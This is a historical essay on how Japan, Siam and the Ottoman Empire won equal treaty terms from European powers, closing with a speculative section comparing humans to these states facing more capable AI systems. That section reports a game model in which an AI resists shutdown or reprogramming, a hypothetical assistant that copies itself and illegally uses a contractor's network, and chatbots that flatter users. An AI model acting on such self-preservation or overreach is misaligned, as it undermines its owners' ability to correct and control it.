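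The art critic Okakura Kakuzō (Tenshin) rejected the test of civilization itself. In *The Book of Tea* (1906), which he wrote in English, he remarked that Westerners called Japan civilized only after the slaughter in Manchuria. He added that the Japanese would gladly remain barbarians if their claim to civilization had to rest on "the gruesome glory of war", and would rather wait until foreigners respected their art and ideals. Okakura could say this because Japan had already won the war, whereas foreign consuls were still trying cases in Yokohama when Fukuzawa wrote his book.

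### Islamic principles and European institutions

In the Ottoman Empire, the poet and journalist Namık Kemal argued that constitutional rule was not foreign. He had fled to Europe in 1867 with other critics of the government, and made his case in *Hürriyet* ("Liberty"), the newspaper they published in London. He pointed out that the Koran tells the Prophet to consult the believers about public affairs. He also argued that a Muslim ruler received his authority from the community, through an oath of allegiance, and so could not use it as he pleased. In Kemal's view, the Tanzimat ministers had weakened the Islamic law that used to restrain the government and had put nothing in its place, and an elected assembly would restore that restraint.

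Kemal expected religious opponents to object that a parliament was an innovation. He replied that steamships were too, yet nobody proposed to give them up and lose Crete to the Greeks. He could find the principle of consultation in Islam, but not the chambers and procedures that would make a sultan respect it, so he recommended the French constitution of 1852 as a model for the assembly. Kemal helped draft the Ottoman constitution of 1876, but within a year or so Abdülhamid II had banished him and closed the parliament.

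Other Ottomans differed over how much to adopt from Europe, as Palabıyık shows in a history of *medeniyet*, the Turkish word that Ottoman diplomats coined for "civilization" in the 1830s. Saffet Pasha, a minister of education, wrote that Turkey would never escape European intervention unless it accepted European civilization "in its entirety". Ahmed Cevdet, whose commission had written the Mecelle, thought that remedies that worked for other states could harm the Ottomans. Said Halim Pasha, the grand vizier who cancelled the capitulations in 1914, wanted the foreign judges gone but held that Western morals could not be combined with a society founded on Islamic law.

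Most writers took a middle position, favouring Europe's science, administration and army but not its morals. The sociologist Ziya Gökalp gave this position its best-known form. He argued that civilization consisted of rational ideas and institutions that several nations shared and any nation could adopt. Culture (*hars*), in his view, belonged to one nation and rested on feeling, so other nations could not borrow it. He expected Turkish culture and Islam, together with Western civilization, to replace Ottoman civilization, which he considered part of an Eastern one.

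Gökalp's division between culture and civilization is hard to apply. He defines culture to include a nation's law, economy and technology along with its religion, morals and art. By that definition, Turkey replaced part of its culture when it adopted the Swiss civil code in 1926, and also when it imported railway engines. If law belonged to civilization instead, Turkey lost nothing of its own by changing it. A reformer could take reassurance from Gökalp's scheme that the nation would survive, but could not use it to identify beforehand which reforms would end it.

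### King Vajiravudh and the charge of imitation

In newspaper essays of the 1910s, written under the pen name Asvabahu, King Vajiravudh of Siam attacked what he called the cult of imitation. He wrote that some Siamese believed Europeans would respect them if they copied Europeans in everything. He compared the praise they received to the praise an owner gives a dog that has learned a trick, without thinking the dog his equal.

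The king made this complaint although he had adopted many Western practices himself. He had been to school, military college and university in England, and he translated Shakespeare into Thai. He required his subjects to take surnames and founded a uniformed volunteer corps. His motto of nation, religion and king resembled the British "God, King and Country". In September 1917, two months after declaring war on Germany, he gave Siam a new flag in red, white and blue, the colours of its main allies.

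He also had a political reason to condemn imitation. Some of his educated subjects, like the plotters of 1912, wanted to limit his power. By dismissing a constitution as a foreign fashion, he could avoid arguing about its merits. Yet the absolute monarchy he defended as Siamese was largely the work of his father, Chulalongkorn, who had replaced semi-independent nobles and provincial lords with salaried officials, ministries and a conscript army on European lines. Earlier kings had claimed as much authority, but without these reforms they could not enforce it in distant provinces.

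### What has to persist?

A state can remain the same in two senses. Lawyers ask whether it is still the same legal person, bound by its old treaties and debts. Writers such as Sōseki and Gökalp asked whether the country had kept the character that made its independence worth having. Foreign governments recognize the legal person, and its continuity is usually easy to establish. In 1925 the Swiss arbitrator Eugène Borel, who had to decide how to divide the Ottoman debt, treated the Turkish Republic as the same international person as the empire, but his ruling did not address whether the country had kept its character.

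A more demanding answer needs something specific that lasts. The table sets four candidates against the three cases.

| | Japan | Siam | Ottoman Empire / Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynasty or regime | Same imperial house, but the shogun's government fell in 1868 | Same dynasty, but absolute rule ended in 1932 | Sultanate abolished in 1922 |
| Territory | Expanded | Lost outlying lands, kept its centre | Lost most of its land, kept Anatolia |
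| Law and religion | New codes, with more state support for Shinto | New codes, with Buddhism still the king's religion | New codes and no caliphate, but only after 1923 |
| The people's own sense of continuity | Strong, and taught in schools | Strong in the centre, weak in the Malay south | Divided between an Ottoman past and a Turkish one |

The dynasty is the easiest thing to trace, and it gives the sharpest contrast between Siam and Turkey, but it is an unreliable test of whether a state remained the same. By that test, the Ottoman state never obtained equal terms and a new state, Turkey, did. Yet nobody thought France had become a new state each time it changed its government in the nineteenth century. The test also overstates Siam's continuity. When Pridi Banomyong gave notice to the treaty powers in 1936, the king was a schoolboy in Switzerland. Pridi had been a leader of the coup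 that ended absolute monarchy four years earlier. The dynasty survived, but it no longer directed the policy it had begun.

Keeping the same territory works badly as a strict condition for a state remaining itself, because almost every state in Europe had gained or lost some. Siam's losses are also hard to measure, since the old kingdom had no surveyed frontiers and some of the rulers it gave up had also paid tribute to a second overlord. The Ottoman Empire is a harder case because losing territory changed what kind of state it was. The sultans had ruled many peoples, and a government that kept mainly Anatolia ruled far fewer. Japan, by contrast, acquired an empire.

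Judged by law and religion, all three states changed a great deal, but only Japan and Siam had to change to regain jurisdiction over foreigners. Turkey gave up the Mecelle and the caliphate after Lausanne, and its leaders had their own reasons for doing so. If a state loses itself by abandoning its religious law, then Turkey changed the most of the three, though it was the least coerced.

People's own sense of continuity seems closest to what the writers cared about. That sense can be sincere even when it is recent, and governments helped to produce it. Japan's constitution of 1889 described a line of emperors "unbroken for ages eternal", but Fukuzawa had pointed out in 1875 that ordinary Japanese had no personal experience of the imperial family for about seven centuries. Schools taught the next generation to feel a loyalty to the emperor that their great-grandparents had mostly given to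 a local lord. In Turkey, official histories of the 1930s emphasized ancient Turkish ancestors in Central Asia over the sultans.

Fukuzawa's criterion, that the same people should go on governing themselves, works best. It lets a country change its rulers, laws and clothes without ceasing to exist, and it explains why Korea ceased to be a state when it was annexed in 1910, even though its emperor kept a title. Japan and Siam meet it, and so does Turkey if the people in question are the Muslims of Anatolia. But the criterion does not define who belongs to the people, and governments decided that while they were reforming.

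### Who paid for the change

To illustrate his grades of civilization, Fukuzawa wrote that China and Japan were semi-developed compared with the West, but that mainland Japanese could be called civilized compared with the Ainu, the indigenous people of the northern islands. The Japanese government acted on a similar view. It renamed the Ainu's main island Hokkaidō in 1869, treated their hunting grounds as state land and gave much of it to settlers. It also banned customs such as the tattooing of women. In 1899, the year the foreign courts in Japan closed, a law offered Ainu families small plots on condition that they farmed them, and provided schools that taught in Japanese.

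Okinawans, whose Ryukyu kingdom Japan had abolished, elected no members of parliament until 1912. Teachers made pupils who spoke the local language wear a wooden tag around the neck. At Osaka in 1903, a show beside the national exhibition put two Okinawan women on display with Ainu, Koreans and indigenous Taiwanese. An Okinawan newspaper protested, but its editors objected more to Okinawans being placed on the same level as the Ainu and Taiwanese than to the ranking of peoples itself.

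Siam's Malay Muslims lived mostly in the former sultanate of Patani. In 1902 Bangkok deposed and imprisoned its last ruler, Abdul Kadir, and sent officials to govern in his place. The treaty of 1909 set the border with British Malaya south of Patani. Siam gave up Kelantan and Kedah, whose rulers, unlike Patani's, kept their thrones under British advisers. A law of 1921 required children to attend primary schools that taught in Thai, and the next year villagers in Patani rose against the government. King Vajiravudh then ordered officials to avoid rules that seemed to oppress Muslims. Islamic judges also continued to decide marriage and inheritance cases, so Siam kept separate laws for one religious group while asking foreigners to accept one law for everybody.

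The Ottoman edict of 1856 promised non-Muslims equality, and both Muslims and Christians complained about it. Cevdet recorded Muslims lamenting that they had lost the privileged position their ancestors had won in battle, and Greeks objecting that the state had put them on a level with the Jews, when they had been content for Muslims to come first. In theory, equal citizens would all serve in the army, but Muslim peasants did most of the fighting. Christians paid a tax in place of service until 1909, when the new constitutional government began to conscript them, and many young Christians emigrated.

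Ottoman officials also applied the language of civilization to their own Muslim subjects. Palabıyık quotes Cevdet's proposal for a military and colonial administration to end the "savagery and nomadism" of tribes in Anatolia and Bosnia.

Ottoman Christians suffered the most. Before the First World War, about one in five people in what is now Turkey was not Muslim. After the genocide of the Armenians, the flight of the Greeks and the population exchange, the figure was about one in forty, so few Christians remained to benefit from the republic's promise of equality for all citizens.

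The search for recognition does not explain all of this. France and Prussia also imposed a national language on minorities, though other powers already treated both states as equals. Japanese lords had dominated the Ainu for centuries, and wartime fears and nationalism drove the killing of the Armenians. The link is clearest for the edict of 1856, which ministers timed for the peace congress, and for Patani, where a treaty with Britain fixed the border. In Hokkaidō, fear of Russia mattered more. But officials in all three states could use the standard of civilization to justify ranking the people they governed, as Europeans had ranked their states.

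### Borrowing and choice

Defenders of reform had a good reply to the charge that their country was losing itself, because each of these countries had borrowed from others for centuries without losing its identity. Japan had taken its writing system and its first law codes from China, and Buddhism by way of Korea, yet in 1870 people still regarded Japanese scholars who read Chinese as Japanese. The Siamese court used Brahman rituals and many Khmer words. The Ottomans modelled their poetry on Persian works and their law on Arab ones.

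Kume Kunitake, who wrote the official account of the Iwakura mission, made this case carefully. Fukakusa's *文明開化と「進歩」について考える* ("Thinking about Civilization and 'Progress'") compares him with Fukuzawa and Sōseki, among others. Kume criticized Japanese who threw out everything old and called it progress, yet he valued his countrymen's ability to imitate. Some Ottoman Islamists went further and claimed that Europe had learned its science from Muslims, so borrowing it back was no humiliation. The linguist Şemseddin Sami thought such pride harmful and remarked that nobody could run a locomotive on the philosophy of the medieval thinker Ibn Rushd (Averroes).

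Reformers also chose what to adopt and what to keep. When Ottoman officials first had a treatise on international law translated, they picked one by the Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel, who derived law from nature and so from something all peoples shared. Palabıyık contrasts it with the more fashionable textbook by the American Henry Wheaton, who treated law as the product of European states. Japanese reformers chose to leave authority with the head of a household in their civil code. Siam's upper classes kept polygamy legal until 1935, although Europeans had criticized it for decades.

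Sōseki had already granted that Japan had learned from Korea and China. He accepted borrowing as such, but objected to the speed and compulsion of borrowing from the West, which left no time to decide what was worth keeping. The treaties partly support his view. Japan could refuse foreign judges and choose between French and German legal models, but it could not have both kept its old criminal law and ended consular jurisdiction.

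Few people took part in choosing. Siam had no parliament until 1932, and the first Ottoman parliament lasted less than a year. Fukuzawa had wanted the whole nation to decide such things. Japan came nearest to this in 1892, when a parliament elected by about one person in a hundred voted to postpone the civil code.

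## What actually secured recognition?

Japan, Siam and the Ottoman Empire carried out reforms partly to persuade foreign powers to treat them as equals. Historians disagree about whether the reforms worked. Some think the powers accepted a country as an equal once it met their standards. Others credit military strength, rivalries among the powers, or lawyers who argued for equality in the powers' own terms.

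### Did the powers apply a real test?

Gerrit Gong's 1984 study of the standard of civilization is the main case that reform secured recognition. As Lai summarizes it, the standard covered government, law, diplomacy and the safety of foreigners, and also required a state to follow the accepted practices of "civilized" society.

The best evidence for Gong's argument is that governments wrote legal reform into their agreements. In 1894 Britain required Japan to bring its suspended codes into force before their new treaty could take effect, and Siam's treaties tied the end of foreign privileges to its legal codes. In 1902 Britain promised to give up its courts in China once it was satisfied with Chinese law and how judges applied it. In 1926 a commission of the treaty powers examined China's legal system and reported that it needed further reform before the powers gave up their courts there.

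Turkey is the hardest case for Gong to explain, because the Allies spent months at Lausanne arguing that Turkish courts could not yet be trusted with foreigners, then abolished the capitulations anyway.

Lai objects more broadly that no standard existed. He shows that the lawyers who used the word "civilization" could not say what it meant. Thomas Walker called the term "purely relative" in 1895, and T. J. Lawrence thought that no general rule was possible and that the powers had to judge each case on its merits. The lawyers also disagreed about how a state joined the family of nations. Walker required "regular recognition" without defining it, while W. E. Hall thought a state did not need to accede expressly.

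Lai goes too far, because officials without a fixed list can still make specific demands, as Britain did over Japan's codes. But he has found a weakness in Gong's last requirement, that a state conform to whatever Europeans accepted, because a historian can always find something the state had failed to do. Linklater (2016), in *The 'Standard of Civilisation' in World Politics*, describes the British foreign secretary's dinner for the Iwakura mission in August 1872, where the envoys made a good impression by wearing European clothes. A member of the Swedish embassy remarked on their "unusually high level of culture" for "Easterners". No treaty mentioned clothes, though they may well have helped Japan.

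### A legal system that belonged to the state

Kayaoglu offers a narrower explanation that is easier to test. In *The Extension of Westphalian Sovereignty* (2007), he argues that Western states gave up their courts in non-Western countries when those countries had state-based legal systems, in which the state's own laws and courts prevailed over religious and customary ones. In his view, neither power nor culture explains the timing. His argument would explain why Japan overtook the Ottomans, who had adopted a French-style penal code first but kept their religious courts.

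Iran fits this explanation well. In 1927 its government gave a year's notice that it would end consular jurisdiction. In May 1928, just before the deadline, it hurried the first part of a civil code through parliament.

Kayaoglu also offers evidence against explanations based on power. He finds little sign that the Western powers used their courts to compete with each other. British officials regularly asked other governments how they would respond to Japanese requests, and he says the powers presented a united front at Tokyo in 1882, Washington in 1921 and Lausanne in 1923. Lausanne is a doubtful example, since France and Italy had already made their own arrangements with Ankara.

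Kayaoglu also points out that strength did not give non-Western states their own courts abroad. The Ottoman Empire never claimed consular jurisdiction in the small Balkan states, although many Muslims lived there. He treats Japan as the one exception, and says it effectively imposed its jurisdiction in Korea and China only after foreign courts in Japan had closed. But Japan gained consular courts in Korea by treaty in 1876, twenty-three years before that, and in Siam in 1898. Japan was imposing consular courts on weaker states while it was still subject to them itself, which fits an explanation based on power better than it fits his.

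Turkey's case fits Kayaoglu's explanation as poorly as it fits Gong's. The Ottoman government had put the religious courts under the justice ministry in 1917, but the change did not survive the empire's defeat. When the Allies signed at Lausanne, Turkey still had religious courts and a civil code drawn from Islamic law. In his chapter *The Ottoman Empire's Elusive Dream of Sovereignty* (2010), Kayaoglu observes that negotiations over the capitulations centred on the Ottoman legal system, as they had in Japan and China. The delegates did focus on the legal system, but Turkish courts had not greatly improved by the time the agreement was reached.

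### Power and the language of civilization

Lai thinks that power decided these questions and that "civilization" mostly made the results look respectable. He traces Japan's understanding of this to a dinner that the German chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, gave for the Iwakura mission in Berlin in March 1873. Bismarck told his guests that great powers used the law of nations when it suited them and turned to force when it did not. By 1878 Fukuzawa Yukichi was writing that a hundred volumes of international law were worth less than a cannon.

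According to Lai, the Japanese nevertheless took international law seriously, as a set of technical rules that a skilful government could use. But Chinese officials learned it from the American missionary W. A. P. Martin, who published a Chinese translation of Henry Wheaton's textbook in 1864 and presented the law as part of a natural moral order. Most officials read no foreign languages and depended on Martin's translations for the next thirty years. Lai argues that they therefore expected justice from the law and did not see how Japan could use it to brand China as barbarous in 1894.

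This part of Lai's argument is hard to reconcile with the rest. If governments used "civilization" only to justify decisions they had already made on the basis of power, it should not have mattered that China argued badly. Lai himself says that the Chinese and Japanese navies were similar in size in 1894. He seems to believe that language had some influence of its own on foreign governments, at least when they were undecided.

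Military success does not easily explain Britain's 1894 treaty with Japan, because Japan had not yet won a major foreign war. But Japan was already growing stronger, and a government can respect an army before it wins. The Ottoman defeat of Greece in 1897 is stronger evidence against this explanation. The Ottoman army won in about a month, yet the powers made the sultan return nearly all the territory he had taken, and Greek subjects in the empire kept consular protection. Greece was small and defeated, but the larger powers would not let the sultan use his victory to weaken a system on which their own merchants relied.

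### Siam between Britain and France

Siam kept its independence without winning a major war against a European power. A common explanation is that it lay between British Burma and Malaya on one side and French Indochina on the other, and that Britain and France both preferred a weak buffer state to a shared border.

The crisis of 1893 showed how much Siam depended on this position. Siamese forts at the mouth of the Chao Phraya fired on French gunboats, which still reached Bangkok, and France followed with an ultimatum and a blockade. A mistaken report that the French had ordered a British warship to leave caused a brief war scare in London, but Britain advised Siam to give in, and Siam gave up its land east of the Mekong.

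On 15 January 1896 Britain and France signed a declaration about Siam without consulting it. Each promised not to send troops into the basin of the Chao Phraya and some neighbouring rivers without the other's consent, and not to seek exclusive privileges there. The declaration protected Bangkok and the central plain, where most of Siam's people and trade were, but not the Malay peninsula in the south or the provinces along the Mekong in the east. In a secret agreement of 1897, Siam promised not to cede any of its territory on the peninsula without British consent.

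Siam's later territorial losses support the buffer explanation. All the land it ceded to France and Britain between 1904 and 1909 lay outside the area that the declaration protected. The two powers were respecting each other's interests at least as much as Siam's sovereignty.

Siam's position as a buffer between Britain and France explains its survival much better than it explains the closing of the consular courts. The declaration of 1896 did not affect those courts, and Britain and France had settled most of their colonial disputes by 1904, before they made their main concessions on jurisdiction. Their rivalry had also made the jurisdiction problem worse in one respect, because French officials registered thousands of people in Siam as French subjects, partly to extend French influence.

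The Ottoman Empire is the strongest counterexample to the claim that great-power rivalry secured recognition. Powerful states competed over the empire for a century, which helped it survive, but they repeatedly joined together to defend the capitulations. Rivalry did sometimes give the Ottomans an opportunity. The Porte cancelled the capitulations in 1914 because the powers were at war with one another, and Germany accepted the cancellation in 1917 because it needed the Ottomans as an ally. Miyazaki notes a similar argument that Britain revised its treaty with Japan because it feared Russian expansion.

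### Lawyers who used the powers' own terms

In 1878 a Chinese and a Japanese delegate attended for the first time when the Association for the Reform and Codification of the Law of Nations, a society of lawyers and reformers, met in Frankfurt. Guo Songtao, China's minister in London, hoped that international law would improve his country's relations with others. Ueno Kagenori, the Japanese delegate, praised the association's "cosmopolitan" aims. The American lawyer David Dudley Field answered that consular courts had to stay until there was "something like a parity of civilisation" between East and West. He mentioned torture in China and said crucifixion had been common in Japan until recently, and Ueno replied that Japan had abolished it.

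Becker Lorca, in *Mestizo International Law*, uses this exchange to show how non-Western lawyers worked. Ueno accepted that a standard existed but disputed where Japan stood in relation to it. In his earlier article *Universal International Law* (2010), Becker Lorca argues that jurists from Japan, the Ottoman Empire and Latin America studied European international law, adopted its categories and reinterpreted them to cover their own states. On this view, international law became universal both because Europeans spread it and because outsiders adopted and adapted it.

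*Agency, Universality, and the Politics of International Legal History* (2010), Umut Özsu's reply to the article, gives examples of this in practice. Japanese lawyers argued that Japan met each requirement of the standard, with working courts, professional judges and published codes. Other jurists used the standard against their neighbours, as when the Russian lawyer F. F. Martens sharply distinguished Russia's status from that of the states to its south and east.

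China is the strongest evidence against Becker Lorca's argument, as his own book shows. It had excellent lawyers by the First World War. Wellington Koo, who studied at Columbia University and spoke for China at Paris in 1919, later became a judge of the International Court of Justice. Yet China's efforts to end its unequal treaties failed until the Second World War. The Ottoman Office of Legal Counsel also wrote scores of opinions, but these did not close any consular courts.

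Becker Lorca's argument is more persuasive about the rules than about the timing of particular treaties. His account ends with the Montevideo Convention of 1933, in which the United States and Latin American governments defined a state by its population, territory, government and capacity to deal with other states, without mentioning civilization. The convention also stated that foreigners could not claim more extensive rights than nationals, the principle Siam and Japan had been trying to establish for decades. But the convention came too late to explain the concessions to Japan or Turkey.

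### Eight concessions compared

The table lists the main concessions alongside the conditions that each explanation emphasizes. The dates are when governments signed, and 1911 is also when Japan's new tariff treaties took effect.

| Concession | State of the codes | Recent victory | Rivalry at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1856: the powers admitted the Porte to the public law of Europe | French-style commercial code, no civil code | Crimean War, as an ally of Britain and France | Britain and France against Russia |
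| 1894: Britain agreed to close its courts in Japan | Penal code in force, civil code postponed | None (war with China began days later) | Britain against Russia |
| 1907–09: France moved its Asian subjects, and Britain all its subjects, into Siamese courts | Penal code in force from 1908, no civil code | None | Britain and France, mostly settled by 1904 |
| 1911: Japan gained tariff autonomy | Complete | Over Russia in 1905 | Little, since Britain and Japan were allies |
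| 1920: the United States gave up its court in Siam | Penal code in force, civil code in preparation | A small part in the Allied victory of 1918 | Little |
| 1923: the Allies gave up the capitulations in Turkey | Ottoman codes, with religious courts still open | Over Greece in 1922 | Allies divided, with Soviet Russia on good terms with Ankara |
| 1925: France and Britain accepted Siamese courts for all their subjects, with safeguards | Penal code in force, civil code unfinished | As in 1920 | Little |
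| 1937: Britain and France gave up their last privileges in Siam | Complete | None | Both worried about Japan |

Only two of the eight concessions came after the legal codes were complete. One of these, Japan's in 1911, concerned customs duties, so the state of its courts can hardly have been decisive. Five concessions followed a victory, but Siam played a tiny part in the Allied victory, and the Ottoman Empire's victory in 1856 did not win it equal terms. Rivalry among the powers was strong in 1856, 1894 and 1923, but weak when Siam got its American treaty in 1920.

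Gong and Kayaoglu could fairly reply to the column on codes that signing a treaty is different from carrying it out. Britain signed in 1894 but kept its courts in Japan until 1899, a year after the last books of the civil code came into force. France and Britain kept a right to remove cases from Siamese courts, which was to last until the codes were complete and, under the treaties of 1925, for five years afterwards. The powers were willing to promise to give up their privileges in expectation of reforms, but wanted to see the reforms before they gave up the last safeguards. That explanation fits Japan and Siam but not Turkey, which kept full control of its courts under the treaty of 1923 and did not replace its civil code until three years later.

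The table also leaves out what each country offered in return, such as access to Japan's interior or the land Siam ceded. Turkey could offer the Allies an end to a war they no longer wanted to fight.

### China, Korea, Hawaii and Ethiopia

All the concessions in the table went to states that eventually succeeded. Four other countries help show whether the same conditions produced the same results.

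**China.** China declared war on Germany in August 1917, about three weeks after Siam, and well over 100,000 Chinese labourers worked behind the Allied lines in France. It enacted a modern civil code between 1929 and 1931 and recovered its tariff autonomy around the same time, but the British and American courts in China stayed open. Britain and the United States gave them up in treaties signed on 11 January 1943. By then China was their ally against Japan, and Japanese troops held most of the cities where the courts had sat. Two days earlier, Japan had promised to surrender its own privileges to the Chinese government it had set up in Nanjing. China's codes had not been enough by themselves, and the war gave both sides a reason to compete for Chinese support.

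**Korea.** Korea set up new courts in 1895, joined the Geneva Convention and declared itself neutral in 1904. Like Siam, it lay between stronger rivals, but this position protected a state only while its neighbours remained in balance. Britain and France agreed to leave the centre of Siam alone, whereas Japan fought China and then Russia for influence over Korea and won both wars.

Hawaii had a written constitution by 1840. In February 1843 a British naval captain forced its king to cede the islands, and a British admiral restored them in July. On 28 November Britain and France jointly recognized Hawaii as an independent state and promised never to take possession of it. By the 1850s its main treaties placed foreigners under its own courts, where American-born judges sat. This small Polynesian kingdom thus had equal terms decades before Japan did. In January 1893 a group led by American and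 European residents overthrew Queen Liliuokalani while American marines and sailors were ashore. The United States, which had not joined the 1843 declaration, annexed the islands in 1898 during its war with Spain. Japan had protested against the plan in 1897, partly on behalf of its emigrants there, but Britain and France did not intervene.

Emperor Menelik II's army destroyed an Italian invasion force at Adwa on 1 March 1896, and Italy recognized Ethiopia's full independence that October. In 1908 Ethiopia signed a treaty with France that gave French consuls jurisdiction over French nationals until Ethiopian law matched Europe's, and other governments claimed the same privilege. Ethiopia joined the League of Nations in 1923, after promising to act against slavery. Italy invaded again in 1935 and annexed the country in 1936, despite limited League sanctions.

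Gong and Kayaoglu mainly explain how states gained equal treatment, and Hawaii supports them on that point. Hawaii would count against their explanations if they were meant to cover lasting independence, because Westerners trusted its legal system and it still lost its independence to the country most of its foreign judges came from. Ethiopia is a stronger counterexample to the idea that victory brings equal terms, because it accepted consular courts after defeating a European army.

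### Membership, equal terms and rank

Historians disagree partly because they are explaining different kinds of recognition. Legal membership depended heavily on what lawyers wrote and on which governments signed treaties or sent delegates to conferences. In 1905 Lassa Oppenheim listed Turkey and Japan as members of the family of nations, and called the position of Persia, Siam, China, Korea and Abyssinia (Ethiopia) doubtful. He included Turkey although consular courts still operated there, and doubted Siam's position although it had taken part in the Hague conference of 1899. John Westlake had written in 1894 that Turkey's position was anomalous and should not affect how lawyers stated the law. Since lawyers could disagree this much about the same state, a well-argued case could plausibly have changed some minds. The explanations of Gong and Becker Lorca are therefore most useful for legal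 membership.

To grant equal terms, a foreign government had to give something up. An international lawyer's good opinion might make the concession easier to defend in parliament, but ministers also had to consider their merchants, their rivals and what they would receive in return. The state-based legal system that Kayaoglu describes helps explain why Japan and Siam could make convincing offers, while the army in Anatolia better explains the Turkish case.

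Great-power rank is the hardest form of recognition to study because only Japan obtained it. Its victory over Russia seems to have been essential. In 1895 three powers had made Japan return the Liaodong Peninsula, but ten years later none of them stopped it from taking over Russia's lease of a smaller area at the peninsula's southern tip. Victory over a European power was not enough by itself. Ethiopia under Menelik defeated Italy, which counted as a great power, in 1896 but did not become one. Japan also had a modern navy, an alliance with Britain and access to foreign loans. One case is not enough to tell which of these were indispensable.

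### What so few cases can show

Kayaoglu lists sixteen places where British consular courts once operated. In eleven of them, he attributes the end of the system to an occupation or protectorate by an imperial power. Only Japan, Turkey, Iran, Siam and China ended it by negotiation. Some entries are open to dispute, such as Egypt, where the mixed courts outlasted the British protectorate, but consular courts usually ended because the country lost its independence. Tunis and Korea also reformed, hired foreign advisers and appealed to treaties, yet they lost theirs. Anyone who studies only the states that survived can therefore easily mistake something they all did for the cause of their success.

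The eight concessions in the table are not independent either. Siam's negotiators copied clauses from one treaty into the next, and once one power conceded something, it was easier for others to follow. All eight concessions went to just three states, four of them to Siam, so any feature peculiar to Siam is counted four times. With five explanations and so few countries, several combinations of causes will fit the results equally well.

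The rules also changed over eighty years. Winrow (2020), in *Reconstituting sovereignty*, argues that Ottoman and Turkish leaders faced successive standards that required a legitimate state to be "civilised", then "militarist", "popular" and "national". At Lausanne, Turkey claimed to represent a nation, and the peace settlements had made that claim more acceptable. Ali Pasha could not have made the same claim in 1856 for an empire of many peoples. Comparing the two conferences therefore does not isolate the effect of the army.

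Documents from inside a negotiation are often better evidence than comparisons between countries. Austen Chamberlain's private letter of 1925 about Francis Sayre's proposal, for example, shows a minister responding to an argument about legal safeguards. But such letters are rare, and a minister who had decided to give way for other reasons might still have preferred to praise the other country's legal progress, because that was more dignified than admitting he could not hold on to the courts.

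## Could humans gain standing among AI systems by similar routes?

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) expect that humans will have to deal with machines far more capable than themselves. Humans would then be in something like Siam's position in 1855, facing stronger parties with rules of their own. Researchers who discuss this prospect mostly argue from game theory and economics. Any lesson drawn for it from the history of Japan, Siam and the Ottoman Empire is an inference, and is weaker than any conclusion about the three states themselves.

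### What the comparison assumes

The comparison needs four premises:

1. Several AI systems become far more capable than humans at most of what gives one party power over another. This is conjecture, though several companies are trying to build systems that match humans at most valuable work.
2. These systems keep rules in their dealings with one another, as European states did. This is also conjecture.
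3. Humans stand outside those rules. This is conjecture too, and the reverse of the present position, in which companies own AI systems and can switch them off.
4. The systems are able to admit outsiders and sometimes have reason to. European governments did this with Japan, but nobody knows whether AI systems would.

In *A Grand Global Collaboration*, Tsinghua University researchers Li and Wu claim that AI systems already form a society and are already conscious. They point out that chatbots praise users to keep them talking, refuse some requests and exchange data with commercial databases. None of these examples shows AI systems holding one another to a rule. Li and Wu define anything that acts on its own objectives as conscious, but a chess program might meet that definition. They also want a regular convention at which humanity would treat AI society as an equal party. Humans would then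 be granting recognition, not seeking it as Japan, Siam and the Ottoman Empire did.

It is also unclear what would count as "several" AI systems. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine an assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up a home internet connection. The copies work with AI systems from other companies, and the household ends up illegally using a defence contractor's network. Some of the programs have since shut down, and nobody can tell which one made the decision. Nineteenth-century governments knew whom a treaty bound. France, for example, was still bound by its obligations to Siam when French ministers changed. A promise from a system that can copy itself, split or merge is of little use until the parties agree on who made it.

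Standing among AI systems could mean the same three things that recognition meant for the three states. Humans would have legal membership if the AI systems' rules covered them, so that a promise to a human was binding. They would have equal terms if AI systems settled disputes with humans under the same rules they used among themselves and held no one-sided privileges over humans. They would have rank if AI systems needed human consent to settle major questions. Humans have rank today because they decide which AI systems to build and run.

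### Could humans close the gap as Japan did?

Japan closed much of its gap with the European powers in about forty years by copying their weapons and institutions. *Welcome New Players*, a book chapter from the Foresight Institute, an American non-profit that promotes future technologies, suggests a similar course for humans. They could strengthen their own position with biotechnology, neurotechnology (devices that work directly on the nervous system) and AI itself, instead of trying to weaken AI systems. The chapter gives no evidence that this would work.

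AI is improving so fast that it would be hard for humans to catch up this way. METR, an organization that tests AI models, tracks the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person takes to do them. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute put the doubling time at about four months, using a version of METR's measure that requires 80 percent success. Arbel and colleagues mention systems that complete software tasks which take experts nearly five hours. If that length doubled every four months, it would reach about forty hours after a year.

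METR's tasks are mostly software work, and METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Being able to write a large program does not give a system power over anyone, and the trend may slow. But even a much slower trend would outpace anything researchers have achieved by changing humans.

Brain–computer interfaces, which turn brain signals into commands for a machine, have mainly helped people with paralysis. In 2023 researchers at Stanford University reported that an implant let a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly produce 62 words a minute, well under half the speed of ordinary conversation. The implant helps the patient greatly, but it restores an ability that most people already have. Some people propose selecting or editing embryos for higher intelligence. Even if this worked and governments allowed it, the children would need about twenty years to grow up.

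Japan also had an easier gap to close. Its people could learn gunnery, law and engineering as well as Europeans could, but they lacked equipment and training, which European firms and professors were willing to sell. Humans can buy AI systems too, and a government or company that uses them well becomes stronger. But the battleship *Mikasa* had no goals of its own, and its Japanese crew knew how to run it. If the skill stays in the AI system, the buyer depends on both the seller and the system. Humans might avoid this by joining their minds more closely to machines, though it would then be fair to ask, as Sōseki did of Japan, how much of what they were had survived.

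### Would AI systems keep human law?

Legal reform let Japan and Siam offer foreigners courts they might trust. The equivalent for humans would be a legal system that AI systems wanted to use.

In a 2009 blog post quoted in Foresight Institute's *Overcoming Bias : Prefer Law To Values*, the economist Robin Hanson argued for relying on law and compared living among very capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Pensioners have few skills to sell, so they mainly want neighbours who respect their property. If robots "use the same law to keep the peace among themselves" as they use with humans, Hanson thought, humans could live comfortably on what they owned. One reason to expect this is that robbing human pensioners would weaken the rules protecting the robots' own property. Humans would then be on equal terms with robots, at least over property, but would not have equal rank.

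Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, start from present law, under which an AI system belongs to the company that made it. The company has reason to switch off or reprogram a system whose goals differ from its own, so the system has reason to resist. In their model, each side's payoff is 3,000 if neither attacks. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up worse off than if neither had.

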